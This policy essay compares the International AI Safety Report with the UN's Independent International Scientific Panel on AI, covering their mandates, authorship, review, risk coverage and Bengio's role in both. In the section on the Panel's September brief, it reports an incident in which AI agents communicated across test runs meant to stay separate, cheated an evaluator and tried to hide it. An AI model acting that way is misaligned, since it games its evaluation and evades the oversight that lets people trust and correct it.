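Like the Panel, the Safety Report summarizes existing research for governments about once a year and recommends no policies. It is produced outside the UN, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. Its second edition came out in February 2026, five months before the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. Both projects depend on busy scientists and on governments willing to fund them, so it matters whether the Panel adds something or repeats the Safety Report.

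### From Bletchley to a second edition

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned a "state of the science" report on the risks of advanced AI. According to Pouget and colleagues, 28 countries and the European Union supported it, and its first mandate lasted only a year. Bengio's team presented an interim version at the next summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. An encyclopedia article, *International AI Safety Report*, dates the first full edition to 29 January 2025 and credits it to 96 experts, who wrote it for the Paris summit the following month. In October 2025 the team published its first "Key Update", a shorter report between editions, on the implications of recent advances in AI's capabilities.

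The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), assesses what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. Besides Bengio, it names 33 writers and 24 senior advisers, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Of the 14 named secretariat staff, nine work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and five work for Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec.

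Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory group that gives only technical feedback on the draft. The writers decide what to do with that feedback, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

The list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States, which had taken part in the Bletchley summit. The list follows the word "including", so it could be incomplete. But it has 32 entries and the stated total is "over 30", so few names can be missing. American companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, did comment on the draft. The United States also voted against the Panel's membership in the month the edition appeared. Neither assessment therefore has clear backing from the government of the country that produces the most notable AI models.

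Plans for a third edition are less definite than the Panel's plans for May 2027. At a session of the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, Bengio pledged continued support for such reporting, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), but that pledge does not set a publication date. If the interval between the first two editions holds, the third would appear in early 2027, a few months before the Panel's first full annual report.

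### How the two bodies work

Both groups write up existing research and leave policy to governments, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | The Safety Report | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| Who appoints | Britain set up the process under Bengio, and governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
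| Scope | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Authors | 33 writers under one chair | 40 members with two elected co-chairs |
| Review | Outside experts, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Members read each other's drafts |
| Cycle | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates | A yearly report, with briefs when members think them necessary |
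| Funding | British-hosted, with staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Borrowed UN staff, plus gifts from three governments and a private fund |
| Audience | Governments, mainly through the AI summits | The Global Dialogue and the General Assembly |

The Panel has a better claim to represent the world than the Safety Report. Only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Almost all of the report's writers work in Europe or North America, and the clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. The Panel's members have 37 nationalities, but more than half of them work mainly for Western institutions, which narrows the difference. Still, a member from Uganda or Chile helps decide what the Panel publishes, while a government's nominee to the Safety Report can only comment.

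The Safety Report has the better review system. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to the government nominees, the senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. They also thank several dozen informal reviewers, including James Manyika, who co-chaired the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. The Panel has not described any outside review of either of its publications.

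The two groups also involve the AI industry in opposite ways. The Safety Report has 33 writers, none of whom lists a major AI developer as an employer, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others see a draft and may ask for changes. Four of the Panel's members work for large technology companies and share in its decisions, but the Panel has no published arrangement for companies to comment. The Safety Report's approach is safer because companies can correct factual mistakes without having any say over the final wording.

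### Where the subjects overlap

The 2026 Safety Report divides AI's risks into eight sections. The table below matches these with the domains in the United Nations *Preliminary Report* and with the Panel's September brief. Page counts are approximate.

| Risk in the Safety Report | Pages | Where the Panel covers it | How fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | 5 | Human rights and information; child safety | At some length |
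| Influence and manipulation | 7 | Human rights and information | At some length |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | Security | At some length |
| Biological and chemical risks | 7 | A mention under security, and a list of evidence gaps | Briefly |
| Reliability | 5 | AI science; management and reliability | At some length |
| Loss of control | 8 | Security, and the September brief | At some length |
| Jobs | 5 | Economic implications | At some length |
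| Human autonomy | 7 | Culture, autonomy and child safety | At some length |

The Panel covers all eight risks, seven of them at some length. Both groups also describe what AI can do and how developers and governments can manage it.

The Safety Report covers the Panel's subjects much less fully than the Panel covers the Safety Report's. Six of the Panel's seven domains have some counterpart in the Safety Report, but often only a small one. For example, the Safety Report has a section on jobs, whereas the Panel's economics chapter also covers productivity, market concentration and who receives the gains. The Panel's domain on science, health, education and agriculture has no real counterpart. The Safety Report acknowledges that AI is already useful in such fields but says its subject is risk.

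The International AI Safety Report also covers only general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots. Pouget and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this leaves out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. The Panel discusses surveillance, the algorithms that select what people see online, and narrow systems built for one job, such as screening for eye disease.

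Where the two overlap, the Safety Report usually covers the material in more detail. It has more than 150 pages before its references, compared with 46 for the Panel's. Bengio and colleagues spend about 12 pages on what AI might be able to do by 2030, using scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. They consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The Panel's outline of future trajectories is less than a page long. The Safety Report also has about 50 pages on managing risk, including technical safeguards, openly released models and how societies can become more resilient.

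The Panel's less detailed report suits some readers better. A minister's adviser could read the whole *Preliminary Report* in an afternoon and get a reasonable picture of AI, but an official who has to decide which safety tests to require would need the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Biological weapons and hackers who work for states

The two groups differ most on biological risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests had not ruled out that the models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The Panel's members agree that AI is lowering the expertise required, but they list biological risk among the subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

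The Panel's mandate explains part of this. Its members treat the military aspects of chemical and biological risks as outside their mandate, and they wrote only about "non-State actors". The Safety Report does not mention a similar limit when it sets out its scope, and it reports that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

A government that relied on the Panel alone would therefore get an incomplete account of two of the gravest risks. This is a good reason to continue the Safety Report, regardless of how the two compare in quality or speed.

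### The Safety Report made room for the Panel

The best evidence that the two are meant to complement each other is Bengio's foreword to the 2026 Safety Report. He says the team narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. His reasons are that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower scope helps the report complement other efforts, including the Panel.

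The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition treats none of them as a separate subject. The Panel's report covers three of the four substantially, so the overlap would have been considerably larger without this change.

Copyright is covered less well. The Panel's members mention it twice in passing, once as something investors need legal clarity on and once in a list of questions for further study. Disputes over whether companies may train AI on books, music and journalism affect many countries, but no international assessment now covers them properly. Someone needs to check that when one group drops a subject, the other covers it.

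Bengio and colleagues published their edition of the International AI Safety Report before the Panel first met in March 2026, and the Panel's members chose their seven working groups after that. The Safety Report's team therefore decided to leave room for the Panel when there was no programme to check that decision against. The decision is good evidence of what the team intended, but it does not show that the two groups agreed on who would cover what.

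### Did the September brief cross the line?

The Panel's members have not narrowed their own work in return. They chose loss of control over AI agents for their first thematic brief, which is one of the most central subjects in the Safety Report's remaining scope. The report's section on loss of control is the longest of its eight sections on risks.

The Panel broke no rule by doing this. The Safety Report's team drew the line for itself, and resolution 79/325 asks the Panel to assess AI's risks without excluding the most advanced systems. The Panel could hardly have given governments a sensible picture of AI in 2026 if it had to avoid frontier risks.

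The brief also covers the OpenAI incident, which happened after the February edition was published. According to the Panel's assessment page, the agents communicated across test runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. This behaviour bears directly on control. Much of the earlier evidence on such behaviour came from laboratory experiments, but the Panel could show all UN members a case in which agents had affected a real company's systems.

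But Bengio's other team, which writes the Safety Report, could have written much the same thing. Its Key Updates are meant to cover developments between editions, its writers include specialists in testing AI agents, and it already had eight pages on the subject. The subjects the Panel's members first planned to cover, such as child safety, fall outside the Safety Report's narrower scope. The Panel's forty part-time scientists can produce only a few briefs a year, so each brief on frontier risk delays one on a subject that only the Panel covers.

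The brief does go beyond safety research in one respect. In the press release for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", because one company's failure could spread across borders. That point clearly matters to governments that have no AI companies of their own, and the UN is the natural place to make it. So the Panel had a fair reason this time to cover a subject that the division of labour leaves to the Safety Report. If most of its later briefs were also about frontier safety, the division described in the Safety Report's foreword would not hold in practice.

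### The people in both groups

At least three of the Panel's 40 members also hold formal positions on the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio is the only Panel member with a role in writing it, while Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are among its 24 senior advisers. The number could be higher because the report's contributor pages list government-nominated advisers by country, not by name.

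The links are closer when one counts people around the Panel as well as on it. The UN nominated an adviser to the Safety Report. Lucia Velasco, one of its 33 writers, has also worked for the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat. And the Panel draws on research by the other team: at least four of the 386 entries in its reference list have Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor or Rishi Bommasani as lead author, all of them writers of the 2026 Safety Report. (Bommasani's favourable verdict on the Safety Report, that it was the best synthesis available, is therefore not an outsider's.)

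The overlap between the two groups is unsurprising, because the number of people who study advanced AI and are willing to summarise it for governments without pay is limited. If the Panel had excluded everyone who had helped with the Report, it would have lost some of its best-qualified members. The concentration of leadership in one person is harder to explain this way.

### What Bengio's double role helps and harms

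Bengio can do a good deal to prevent wasteful repetition. He knows what each team is planning and can tell the Panel's members when a proposed brief would overlap with upcoming work in the Safety Report. He also has three years' experience of taking a disputed text through outside review. If the Panel adopted even part of the Safety Report's procedure before May 2027, it would gain more than it loses from his work on that report.

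Bengio has more power over the Safety Report than over the Panel's work. He has final responsibility for the Safety Report, and Pouget and colleagues note that Britain gave the chair full editorial control of the first version. On the Panel, he is one of 40 members and shares the leadership with Maria Ressa, whose background and priorities differ from his. A finding he favoured would need broad agreement from colleagues who do not work for him.

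However, his presence at the top of both makes it harder for either to correct the other. If the Safety Report exaggerated a risk, or missed one, the Panel would be an obvious body to point this out. Its members would then have to criticise work for which their own co-chair is responsible. The *Preliminary Report* cites the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times, and never to disagree with it. (It also has two separate entries for it in the reference list, which is probably another sign of haste.)

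The arrangement also exposes the Panel and the report to the same political attack. When Bengio's team published the interim version in 2024, the Irish representative among its advisers dissented briefly because the tone seemed "excessively negative". Many governments want AI's benefits more than they fear its dangers, and some may see the Panel as a second outlet for the same worries. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, so critics can connect it to the Panel and the report through him.

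There is a little evidence that his concerns in one group influence the other. Digital Watch reported that when he was asked at the India summit in February what had changed since the 2025 edition, he pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents. Seven months later, the Panel's first brief was about agents. But by then the OpenAI incident had made news around the world, and a panel of AI experts with a different co-chair would very likely have wanted to examine it too.

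The Panel could reduce these problems without losing Bengio. He could let Ressa and the other members decide how far the Panel relies on the Safety Report and write any passage that evaluates it. The Panel could easily publish a rule to that effect. Bengio will also need to divide his time, since a third edition of the Safety Report in early 2027 would need final edits while the Panel was drafting its full report.

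### The plan for two assessments, and what became of it

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues published a plan for a slow UN assessment and a yearly one by independent scientists. The plan grew out of an expert workshop the month before. The group meant the yearly report to follow on from the British-led team's work.

They wanted a permanent international home for it and compared three candidates:

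- The network of national AI safety institutes had the closest contact with advanced AI, but its members were few and mostly rich.
- The OECD had long experience of producing technical reports every year. Its drawback was its reputation as a club of wealthy countries, in which China was unlikely to be an equal partner.
- The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more independent and more global, but it often had to raise money project by project.

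None of the three has taken over the Safety Report. The UK AI Security Institute still supplies most of its secretariat, now with help from Mila, and the British government holds the report's copyright.

Because the Panel is independent, the UN half of the plan turned out more like the Safety Report than the designers of a two-part system intended. The Panel reports every year without government approval, which removed the contrast on which Pouget and colleagues had based their division of labour. Both assessments are now fast and controlled by scientists, and they differ mainly in their subject and in whom they report to.

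Yet their paper also gives reasons for some overlap. They warned the UN not to rely on the independent group as its only source on advanced AI, because governments with no part in that group might feel excluded and reject the result. They expected the UN to cover the same risks with a wider range of people. They also wrote that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

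To keep the two groups useful to each other, they suggested a written agreement under which the UN would formally request the yearly International AI Safety Report and explain how it would use it. They also suggested that the groups attend each other's meetings and share some advisers or staff, but warned against linking the publication dates or pressing the groups to harmonise their findings. Some of these links exist informally, through Bengio, the shared advisers and the UN's nominee. Neither group mentions a written agreement when it describes how it works.

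### The UN's answer

The Advisory Body also saw the possibility of duplication. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, it advised the UN to build on the work Britain had commissioned, and the Panel's members have done so by citing that work.

The United Nations FAQ answers the question of whether the Panel duplicates existing work by saying that it fills "a specific gap that no existing body currently addresses". It contrasts the Panel with one-off reports and time-limited initiatives, and stresses the Panel's global membership and link to the Global Dialogue. The FAQ does not mention the Safety Report by name.

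This answer is partly right. No other assessment of AI has a mandate from the whole UN membership or a guaranteed place at a meeting open to every government. But the Safety Report is no longer a one-off. Bengio's team had published an interim version, two full editions and a Key Update by the time the Panel first met. The UN's promise not to duplicate "national and regional" work also does not cover the Safety Report, which is international.

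The *Preliminary Report* makes a similar argument. It describes other groups' assessments as valuable but limited by geography, sector or lack of continuity, and calls the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The Safety Report depends on those summits for much of its audience. A host government can change a summit's theme or invite whom it likes, and nobody has to hold another one. By contrast, a General Assembly resolution provides for the Global Dialogue, although governments will review the agreement behind it in 2027.

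In June, Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked the Panel not to duplicate other UN initiatives. The EU asked more broadly how the Panel would maintain "synergies" with relevant work elsewhere. According to the UN transcript, neither co-chair addressed that part of the EU's question in the first round of answers, although Bengio was well placed to do so, having chaired the International AI Safety Report.

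### Is the overlap wasteful?

The complaint about money is weaker than it first appears. The Panel is short of money, but if the Safety Report ended, the British government would not necessarily give the UN what it had been spending on the report. The government has staff who work on advanced AI anyway, and running its own report brings it influence that contributing to a UN fund would not. Closing the Panel would not help the Safety Report much either, because most of the Panel's resources are UN employees on loan.

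Experts' time is the scarcer resource. Reviewers, advisers and the researchers who wrote the underlying studies will receive requests from both teams, probably within the same few months in 2027. Officials have limited time too. A foreign ministry with one person working on AI may read only one assessment a year, and now has to choose which one. The two groups could help by agreeing on a short guide to what each covers. Neither has published one.

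Some overlap is also unavoidable. Any discussion of AI's effect on schools has to explain what AI can do, and any discussion of how to govern agents has to explain how they fail. The Panel would lose credibility with developing countries if it sent them to a British-hosted document for much of that explanation. India seems comfortable with both. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, and its delegation welcomed the Panel's work in June. But only 29 countries nominated advisers to the Safety Report, and the other 164 UN members had no formal part in it.

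The Panel duplicates the Safety Report's work on the risks of advanced AI, but in less depth. It also does work on AI's benefits, the economy, languages, rights and the environment that the Safety Report has never done or has stopped doing. Because the overlap is limited, governments have more reason to manage it than to end either one.

### When two assessments are better than one

Repetition is useful in science because readers can have more confidence in a conclusion that two teams reach separately from the same evidence. If the teams disagree, readers learn that the evidence is open to interpretation. For example, a government that sees the two different treatments of biological risk will know that companies have found grounds for caution, and that a second group of experts was not ready to say how large the danger is.

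Agreement between these two groups is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because they are only partly independent. Both describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that wait for proof may act too late, but those that act early may choose the wrong measures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents a version of this as one of its main findings, but its *Preliminary Report* cites the Safety Report for it. The *Preliminary Report* also cites the Safety Report for the claim that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. An official who read these claims in both documents might mistake them for independent findings.

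The Panel could deal with this quite easily. Its members could state which conclusions they had reached from the original studies and which they had adopted from the Safety Report. On a few important questions, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI agents, some members could assess the evidence before reading the Safety Report's assessment. This would take more time than citing the report, so they would have to choose the questions carefully.

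The Panel also adds some value by reporting later in the year. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July the Panel put the number of weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the field changes quickly enough to make a second assessment useful after five months. If the Safety Report keeps appearing early in the year and the Panel reports in May or July, the Panel should concentrate on what has changed since the Safety Report.

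A second body also gives governments something to fall back on if the first loses credibility or support. On 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on agents came out, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed two AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not prove that anyone altered a finding, but they give governments a reason to want a second opinion from a group with different funding. The Safety Report is vulnerable too, because a single government hosts it and could stop doing so after an election or budget cuts.

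Having two bodies provides insurance only if trouble in one does not spread to the other. It helps that they already have separate secretariats, separate funding and mostly separate authors, but they share a leader, Bengio. His term on the Panel ends in February 2029, and the members could elect new co-chairs sooner. Choosing a successor with no role in the Safety Report would make the two assessments more independent, with almost no downside.
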